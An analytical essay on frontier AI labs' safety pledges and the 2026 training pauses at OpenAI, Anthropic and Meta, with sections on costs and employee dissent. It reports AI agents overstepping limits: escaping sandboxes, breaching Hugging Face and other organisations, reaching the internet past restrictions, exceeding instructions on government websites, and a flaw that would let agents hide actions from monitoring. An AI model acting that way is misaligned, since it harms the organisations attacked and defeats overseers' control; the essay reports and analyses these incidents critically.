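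Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause in other cases. In version 3.4, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where none of the commitments applies. This is a statement of intent, and an outsider couldn't show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of published document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists the company's safety goals, which it describes as public and "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't achieve it. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, by launching its security research projects and completing an internal report on how its data-retention policies could improve safeguards.

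Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing how dangerous its models are, what safeguards they have, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must acknowledge a high risk even if its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the report is adequate and what to do next. But if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust that can elect most of its members must approve the report.

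Outsiders can check these reports better than they could have checked the old pledge, but Version 3.4 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost the whole report. They publish their conclusions, which can embarrass the company, but they can't stop a training run.

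Anthropic could therefore tell the public in a Risk Report that a model was dangerous while continuing to train the model's successor. Under the 2023 policy, the same finding about Anthropic's safeguards would have required it to stop.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the case against them

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the pledge was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

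Anthropic gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. The company had also hoped that governments would act by the time models became this capable, but they had done little. Finally, some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to withstand attacks by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

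Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, and it deserves some credit for openly withdrawing the promise instead. But it had promised to pause if it lacked a safeguard, so the safeguard being impossible is a strange reason to give up the promise. The 2023 pledge was meant to stop the company from building a model it couldn't make safe. It would have mattered most if the necessary security didn't exist, because it would then have required a very long pause.

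A commitment is useful because it binds a company when the company would rather do something else, including when competition is the reason. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and in a footnote it rejected their behaviour as an excuse. If it could drop the pledge because rivals might be reckless, critics can fairly say the pledge was only a plan to pause if doing so required little sacrifice.

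One reasonable defence of the withdrawal is that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The pledge was therefore always weaker than many people believed. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the original simply as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. A promise that a company later withdraws can also do some good while it lasts. Anthropic built its classifiers to comply with the policy, and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks.

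A conditional promise can also be better at getting rivals to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that knows Anthropic will pause regardless does best by racing. If Anthropic pauses only when the rival does, the rival has something to gain by pausing. But the rival has to know what Anthropic wants from it, and Anthropic has to know whether the rival has complied. The new commitments meet both conditions poorly, because Anthropic alone judges what counts as a strong argument for safety and often won't know what its rivals are doing.

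### Rivals' conduct in other frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their safeguards depend on what other developers did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if it could confirm that another developer had released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It could do so only if the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announced the change publicly, and its own safeguards remained more protective than the other developer's.

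Google DeepMind was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It set no minimum comparable to OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival it was responding to.

With version 3.0, Anthropic moved closer to the other two companies. OpenAI's clause covers weakening a safeguard after a rival has behaved badly, while Anthropic's clauses cover when it will delay its own work. They can also require Anthropic to become more careful if its rivals do. But all three companies now had some reason to wait for the others. This resembles the stag hunt, because each company has good reason to be careful only if it expects the others to be. One reckless developer near the front could loosen the obligations of all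 three, even if it had no contact with any of them.

### The June 2026 argument about pausing alone

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic returned to the subject in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, which it thought could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", and that it expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, presented this as a call for a global pause, which was more than Anthropic had asked for.

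Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a company that secretly continued might take the lead. Anthropic pointed out that countries have verified arms agreements before, but those systems took decades to build.

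Anthropic wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less". It would change who led without starting the wider public discussion that is missing.

This is right if the danger comes only from the first system to reach some level of capability, no matter who builds it. In that case, a developer that is seven weeks ahead and stops for six months delays the danger by about seven weeks, because the next company reaches that level by then. A pause by a developer that isn't ahead doesn't delay it at all. If the new leader is less careful, the pause may even make a disaster more likely.

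But many of the dangers in Anthropic's own policy come from each model separately. Thieves can steal any company's weights, and any company can lose control of a model. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 19%. The other two would each have to increase their own risk to nearly 15% to bring the total back to 27%.

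Gan's estimate, which allows rivals to respond, falls in between. In it, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. This supports Anthropic's claim that a lone pause does much less, but not the idea that it changes only the order of the competitors. The estimate depends on rivals slowing down when they have less competition. A follower that sees a new chance to win might speed up instead, as in the 2013 model.

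The value of a pause also depends on how the developer uses the time. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public and gave about 40 organisations access to it, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In the first weeks, by Anthropic's count, the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them. Repaired flaws stay repaired when a rival releases a similar model, so the benefit of this delay can outlast Anthropic's lead. However, Anthropic delayed only the release, and its staff could keep using the model for research. A lone pause in training could also bring lasting benefits if the company used it to develop safety methods that others could adopt, provided the work didn't need a newer model.

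Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would be bad for safety research also depends on the pausing developer being more careful than those that continue. Anthropic may be right about itself, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind could sincerely believe the same about themselves. If all three reason this way, none of them pauses, and at least two are wrong about being the most careful.

Anthropic offers no evidence for its prediction that a lone pause wouldn't start a wider discussion, which is the least certain part of the argument. A company shows that it believes its own warnings much more convincingly by giving up part of its lead than by publishing an essay. This essay was easy to dismiss because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public three days before publishing it, and released two new models five days after. The releases didn't contradict Anthropic's offer, since no rival had agreed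 to stop. But Fudan University saw them as a sign that leading companies won't slow down by choice, and reported little substantive response from the industry.

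## The pauses that followed the incidents of summer 2026

Anthropic had argued in June that a laboratory would achieve little by pausing alone. By the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all stopped or delayed some of their own work without waiting for a rival to do the same. Most of these pauses followed incidents with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. Agents in training or testing had escaped the closed environments their developers had built, and some had broken into other organisations' computers.

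Press reports usually counted two pauses at OpenAI, one in July and one in September. OpenAI's own posts describe several more, and the pauses differed a lot in what stopped.

### OpenAI's stops in July

The earliest halt concerned a model that OpenAI had trained to keep working on a hard problem for a long time. A limited group of staff was using it when it began to fail in ways the company's tests hadn't caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which a developer runs a model. The company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and let staff use the model again after trying out new safeguards.

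How long this took is unclear, and the developer probably gave up little by doing it, since few people were using the model. But it is one of the more informative cases because no outside complaint seems to have prompted it.

The next stop came after OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and reported it without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI admitted its part the following week, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that "immediately" after the incident it stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. "Immediately" presumably means once OpenAI had worked out that the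 agents were its own.

This stop was broad because a model has to run and act to be tested or to learn through RL. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses, fix what it found, and extend monitoring to more of its training. Previously it had monitored the runs it thought most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the pause to July. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, after it had ended, so nobody outside the company could have checked it while it lasted. OpenAI didn't say it had stopped any pretraining, so work on the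 next generation of models may have continued during the pause.

### The holds on Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra, its next flagship model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused the parts of its work on Astra that didn't meet a stricter security standard.

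Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI held the model back because of what it judged the model could do, before anything had gone wrong with it. This hold differs from most of the others in that respect, although OpenAI made the judgement less than a month after an accident had shown how weak its containment was.

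Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may have been the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That depends on what counts as slowing. Anthropic had already withheld its flaw-finding model Mythos Preview from the public in April, but its staff could keep using it. OpenAI restricted work inside the company too, which makes sense if a model could attack other systems before its release.

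In holding back, OpenAI was also partly following its own rules. Its Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, as well as before its release. If OpenAI had carried on as before, it would have broken a published commitment within weeks of a scandal. Still, OpenAI wrote those rules and decided for itself that Astra might meet the threshold. It was also rewriting the rules that month, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

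There is some irony in the timing. Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, OpenAI did roughly what the pledge had described.

As of 18 August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. Its largest planned RL run was on hold, but the company continued smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

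OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. The run had been on hold for at least ten days, or perhaps five or six weeks if the hold began with the July pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so this hold delayed Astra's successors more than Astra itself. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

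By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Part of OpenAI's evidence was a test modelled on the July incident. The test gave an agent a very hard task, which it could try to solve or could abandon to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI reports that Astra never did. This is a big improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about, though the test provides less evidence about new ones.

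GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers within days, with its most advanced security abilities restricted to a small group of testers. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how late it was.

### The September stop

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past the company's internet restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, one of which asked for the capital of France. An employee acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff took more than two hours to stop it by hand, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

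The incident seems to have caused no serious damage, but it embarrassed OpenAI, which had restarted its largest run only 23 days earlier because it had upgraded its security. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the pause to the failure of those upgrades. The means of stopping the run had failed, although the monitoring had worked.

OpenAI responded with its broadest pause of the year. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. OpenAI also said it would never resume training the model that had escaped.

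OpenAI published its account on 25 September, the same day it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites during the summer. Condon connects the pause with that disclosure, which came a few hours earlier, while OpenAI itself attributed the pause to the escape. On the government websites, the agents seem to have gathered only public information, but they went beyond their instructions, for example by posting what they had found at the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet.

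The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which is right if counted from the incident on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. But OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September. If it began only then, as Condon's account implies, most of the affected work stopped for about six days.

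OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its shutdown systems. According to The Tribune, OpenAI reported that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This limited claim does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice.

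Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, asked in September whether OpenAI would find the root cause or put on a "Band-Aid" and restart as soon as possible. It is still unclear which it did. OpenAI did considerably more than repair the one gap the agent had used, but outsiders had no chance to inspect the repairs before training resumed. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

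A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review they had conducted of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review predates the September repairs and so doesn't assess them, but it shows that outside reviewers could find problems in OpenAI's systems when they had access.

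OpenAI also gave up a release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had found the original Astra much better than its predecessor in this respect. The news came out on 28 September, during the training pause, but the two decisions had different causes. Better sandboxes would have let OpenAI resume training, while GPT-6.1's problem was its own behaviour, which customers would have had to deal with on their own systems.

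### Anthropic, Meta and the companies that reported no pause

Anthropic had incidents too. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In response, the company halted external cyber evaluations, paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, and reassigned engineers, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

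An RL environment is a set of tasks and the simulated surroundings in which a model attempts them. A laboratory can pause the risky environments and keep training on the rest, so Anthropic's hold was narrower than OpenAI's two-week stop. The halt to evaluations is a stranger kind of pause because it doesn't make any model less capable. It removes the danger that a test will get out of control, but while it lasts the company learns less about what its models could do in an attack.

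Anthropic still released new models, launching Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the post and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the release of its Muse model because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He used the delay to suggest that a company could deal with such problems by itself, so the industry didn't need the joint slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just proposed. Meta loses relatively little by holding back a model for a while, because its advertising business funds the company and its models weren't in the lead.

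Google, xAI and DeepSeek don't appear to have announced a comparable pause, although The Straits Times lists Google DeepMind among the developers whose models had caused breaches in recent months. Google dropped a planned model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, but no public evidence connects that decision with safety. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August, both while OpenAI was holding back its largest run. Any of these companies could have paused a training run privately, as OpenAI did in July. The public record includes only disclosed pauses, so it may over-represent companies that had an incident to explain.

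### The pauses side by side

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-horizon model | Failures during internal use | Unclear; over by 20 July | New tests and safeguards |
| OpenAI: frontier models running code or online tools in research | Hugging Face attack | Varied by job, from July | A security check of each job |
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models for release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring |
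| OpenAI: parts of the work on Astra | Possible Critical cyber ability | From 7 August; varied by job | A move to more secure systems |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Hugging Face attack and early findings about Astra | At least ten days, to 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September | 11 days from the incident; about six from the announcement | Repairs after agents had attacked its systems |
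| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI shelved the release | None known |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Breaches during security tests | Several weeks for the environments | Unclear |
| Meta: release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |

In each case the developer decided for itself whether it had met the condition for restarting. OpenAI's conditions became more specific. In August it required stronger security and evidence of good behaviour, and in September it had agents try to break out of its systems before it resumed.

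### Why the companies stopped

Security concerns best explain the scope of most of these pauses. OpenAI stopped work in which a model could run code or reach other computers, but continued work that it could contain. It restarted each job when it had a safer place to run it. A company would respond to faulty equipment in the same way. OpenAI would have had some reason to do this even if it cared only about its own business, because an agent that can get out of a sandbox can also damage the company's systems or leak its secrets.

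In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested that AI companies might judge success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. An airline that grounds its planes after a fault hasn't decided to fly less in future. OpenAI's summer pauses look similar, because the company was preparing to do far more training while it repaired its research systems. Its August newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, reported the slowdown and also announced that OpenAI was joining a data-centre project in Ohio of about eight gigawatts.

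OpenAI's decisions suggest that some people there were worried about the systems themselves as well as about security. If the only fault had been in the sandbox, OpenAI could have fixed it in September and gone on training the model that escaped. Instead it abandoned the model, losing whatever it had spent on the training. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model behaved. Sam Altman gave a similar reason in August, in a post quoted by SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. He wrote that progress was extremely rapid and that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A chief executive would say this whatever his motives, so the abandoned model is better evidence than the post.

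Legal exposure probably mattered too, though it's hard to separate from the other factors. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity. If OpenAI had knowingly kept running the same systems and they had attacked somebody else, the second attack would have been much harder to call an accident.

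The political pressure was less consistent. American lawmakers wanted the companies to slow down, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July. The Trump administration had earlier tried to restrict who could use models with strong hacking abilities, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. But in late September, as OpenAI's widest pause began, Trump said that the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes". He wasn't forcing OpenAI to stop, but the company might still have hoped that stopping would prevent stricter laws. OpenAI was also asking California to extend SB 53, its frontier AI safety law, to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs of serious incidents. OpenAI had just started to do much more of this monitoring, so the change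 would have made its rivals bear a similar expense.

Concern for reputation explains the announcements better than it explains the pauses. A company that paused mainly for show would want people to know from the start, but OpenAI disclosed the July pause after it had ended. In September it announced a pause on the same day as the bad news about government websites, which gave reporters something more reassuring to write about. That may have affected the timing of the statement, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI then spent days attacking its own systems.

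The Astra hold of 7 August is the hardest to explain by outside pressure alone, since the model hadn't harmed anyone and the public knew little about it. But OpenAI had just seen in the Hugging Face attack how an accident with a stronger model might begin. Without the attack, OpenAI might have interpreted the same test results more favorably.

### What the pauses cost OpenAI

On 30 November, two months after training resumed, OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. It was arguing for common safety standards, so that cautious developers wouldn't fall behind careless ones, and that argument is stronger if caution puts a developer at a disadvantage. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say who would check that laboratories were following the standards.

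At the recent rate of increase in Epoch AI's capabilities index, the 11 lost days amount to roughly 0.4 points, or a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Adding the two weeks of the summer pause brings the loss to almost one point, or half the lead.

The real loss was probably smaller in some ways, because OpenAI continued some of its research during the summer pause and its engineers could use the time in September for repairs they would have had to make eventually. It was probably larger in other ways, because the holds on Astra and the largest run lasted longer than the headline pauses. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

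Some of the expense was trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, enough to bring in $15 million in a little over three hours.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If the total is fixed, the company can do about a sixth less monitored work. If all of OpenAI's progress depended on that work and slowed in proportion, it would lose two months every year, compared with 25 days for the two pauses together. The actual loss must be smaller, because much of OpenAI's research doesn't involve monitored agents. But a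 permanent safeguard can slow a developer more than a temporary pause, and a rival that doesn't adopt it keeps the advantage.

Competitors didn't wait for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the escape, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Both companies must have trained these models mostly or entirely before OpenAI stopped, so the models weren't a result of the pause. Any advantage they gained from those 11 days would have shown up in later models.

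OpenAI's most visible loss came from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. After GPT-6 Astra in early September, OpenAI had no new flagship on the index until GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks later. In that time Google first matched GPT-6 Astra and then took the top place with Gemini 4 Carbon. Releasing GPT-6.1 on schedule might have kept OpenAI in the lead for a few more weeks. GPT-6.2 was at worst slightly behind Anthropic's best model when it came out, and nobody can say how much of that gap was due to the pauses.

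Customers don't seem to have left. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and the rise from $40 billion in August is steep enough to warrant some suspicion. But even if the figure is too high, there is no sign that revenue fell. One would not expect a pause in training to reduce it, since OpenAI kept selling its current models and had just released a better one.

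OpenAI did put off one potentially much larger source of money. By mid-September it had said that it wouldn't go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. It made that decision before the September pause, so the delay wasn't a cost of the pause. The delay may not have been much of a sacrifice either, because OpenAI was still finding out what its agents had done over the summer. It would have had to describe all of that to investors, and might have got a poor price for its shares.

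## Pressure from employees

OpenAI's managers ordered the pauses of summer 2026, but others can stop a company's work too. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff forced their board to reinstate their chief executive by threatening to leave together. It's much less certain whether employees could force a company to slow down, or how many would want to.

### What employees can do

An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast has several options:

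- Leaving. One resignation deprives the company of some skill and may embarrass it, while a mass resignation can stop its work.
- Refusing a particular job. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that nine Google engineers had refused to build a security feature the company needed for military contracts, and that managers postponed it.
- Speaking publicly, either by name or anonymously through a reporter.
- Informing a regulator. Since January 2026 California's SB 53 has protected staff who manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities.
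- Steering recruits, by advising them to go elsewhere or to ask for better safety practices before they accept.

Refusing work could be the most powerful form of employee pressure, because so few people know how to run a very large training job. By refusing, a few dozen pretraining engineers could probably delay a model for longer than a petition with a thousand signatures would. But there appear to be no public reports of a group at a frontier developer refusing to train a model.

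### What holds them back

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees gradually come to own them by staying. An engineer granted $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $3 million if she leaves after one year, or $9 million if the shares have tripled in value. Leaving on principle therefore becomes more expensive as the company succeeds, and the company may be most successful when its models are powerful enough to frighten her. She may also avoid criticizing the company publicly, since that might lower the value of the shares she already owns.

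Confidentiality terms make employees' warnings less convincing. Most technology companies forbid staff to reveal trade secrets, and in AI the evidence that a model is dangerous is usually secret too, because it comes from internal tests of unreleased systems. A critic who keeps to the contract can say she is worried but can't show outsiders why. Non-disparagement terms go further and forbid criticism of the company, even if it relies only on public information.

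Employees may also doubt that leaving would achieve anything. A large company can usually replace one researcher, and the replacement may care less about safety. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone. In both cases, nobody acts if everyone who is worried reasons this way. Still, a company that loses its most cautious people will hear fewer objections.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rejects this reasoning. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier laboratory. He thought the danger was now so great that the situation wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, and that when one person or laboratory stops, others can stop more easily. He admitted that his conclusion depends on how great the danger is. thezvi didn't yet agree, but was much less sure than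 he had been two weeks earlier.

Employees may also lose power as AI improves. Their threats to resign work because the company can't do its research without them. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and if models could also do most of the research, employees would have little power to stop recursive self-improvement just when they had the most reason to try.

### The 2024 departures and "Right to Warn"

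In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Later that month it announced a safety committee of directors and said it had begun training its next frontier model. There is no sign that the departures slowed OpenAI down.

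A dispute over exit terms had a much clearer effect. That month, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave as it approached AGI, had refused to sign, risking shares that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

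Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days the company released most former employees from the promise and said they would keep their shares.

It's hard to see why OpenAI would have done this without the publicity, so this is probably the best example of dissent changing a frontier developer's behaviour. But the concession was easy, because OpenAI was giving up a way of silencing critics that had become more embarrassing than useful, and its research could continue at the same speed.

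On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that an employee had earned.
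- They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff discuss risks publicly, provided that they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

The fourth is the most demanding, because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed. No frontier developer appears to have accepted all four. SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, which covers part of the second.

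All four principles concerned employees' freedom to speak, and the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years later, hundreds of employees put their names to a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the American government to support international work on the technology and rules that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

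They were asking for the means to slow down later. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list of names, recorded 1,134 signatories on the first day. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total passed 1,200 the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) gives a figure of 1,324 a few days later. Almost half of the first-day signatories worked at Anthropic, so the list doesn't show equal concern across the industry. It also includes salespeople, recruiters and others with no direct part in training models.

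Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories were anonymous, even though signing carried little obvious risk at Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei signed, as did Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta AI. With so many executives on it, the list looks more like joint lobbying by staff and management than staff pressure on management.

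The statement contains no request to the companies. Its signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which gave employers a reason to carry on until governments acted. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had become chief scientist at Thinking Machines, went further in a comment on his signature, writing that laboratories should start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

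Staff had made a more direct demand earlier in 2026. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist Pentagon pressure to loosen restrictions on military use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had already refused to let its technology be used to guide fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement it had rejected. Supporting the letter would have required managers at both companies to give up that arrangement.

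The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* also wanted different things, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse at roughly 40%. thezvi quotes both. The signers could agree to request tools because the request left open when anyone would use them.

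Anthropic and OpenAI immediately endorsed the employees' call for tools to pace AI. In Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it". In thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". It hoped to contribute to government-led work. Meta declined to comment, and Google didn't immediately respond.

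Neither endorsement included a promise to slow down. OpenAI did stop some of its training that summer, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause. The company would almost certainly have paused without the statement.

The statement may have had more influence on politicians. In August Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. He went further than the mild statement, demanding that they pause, and quoted their companies' earlier promises to stop. But the government the signatories had appealed to was reluctant to slow the industry, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws by early December.

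### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher at Anthropic, was one of the people who signed in July. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

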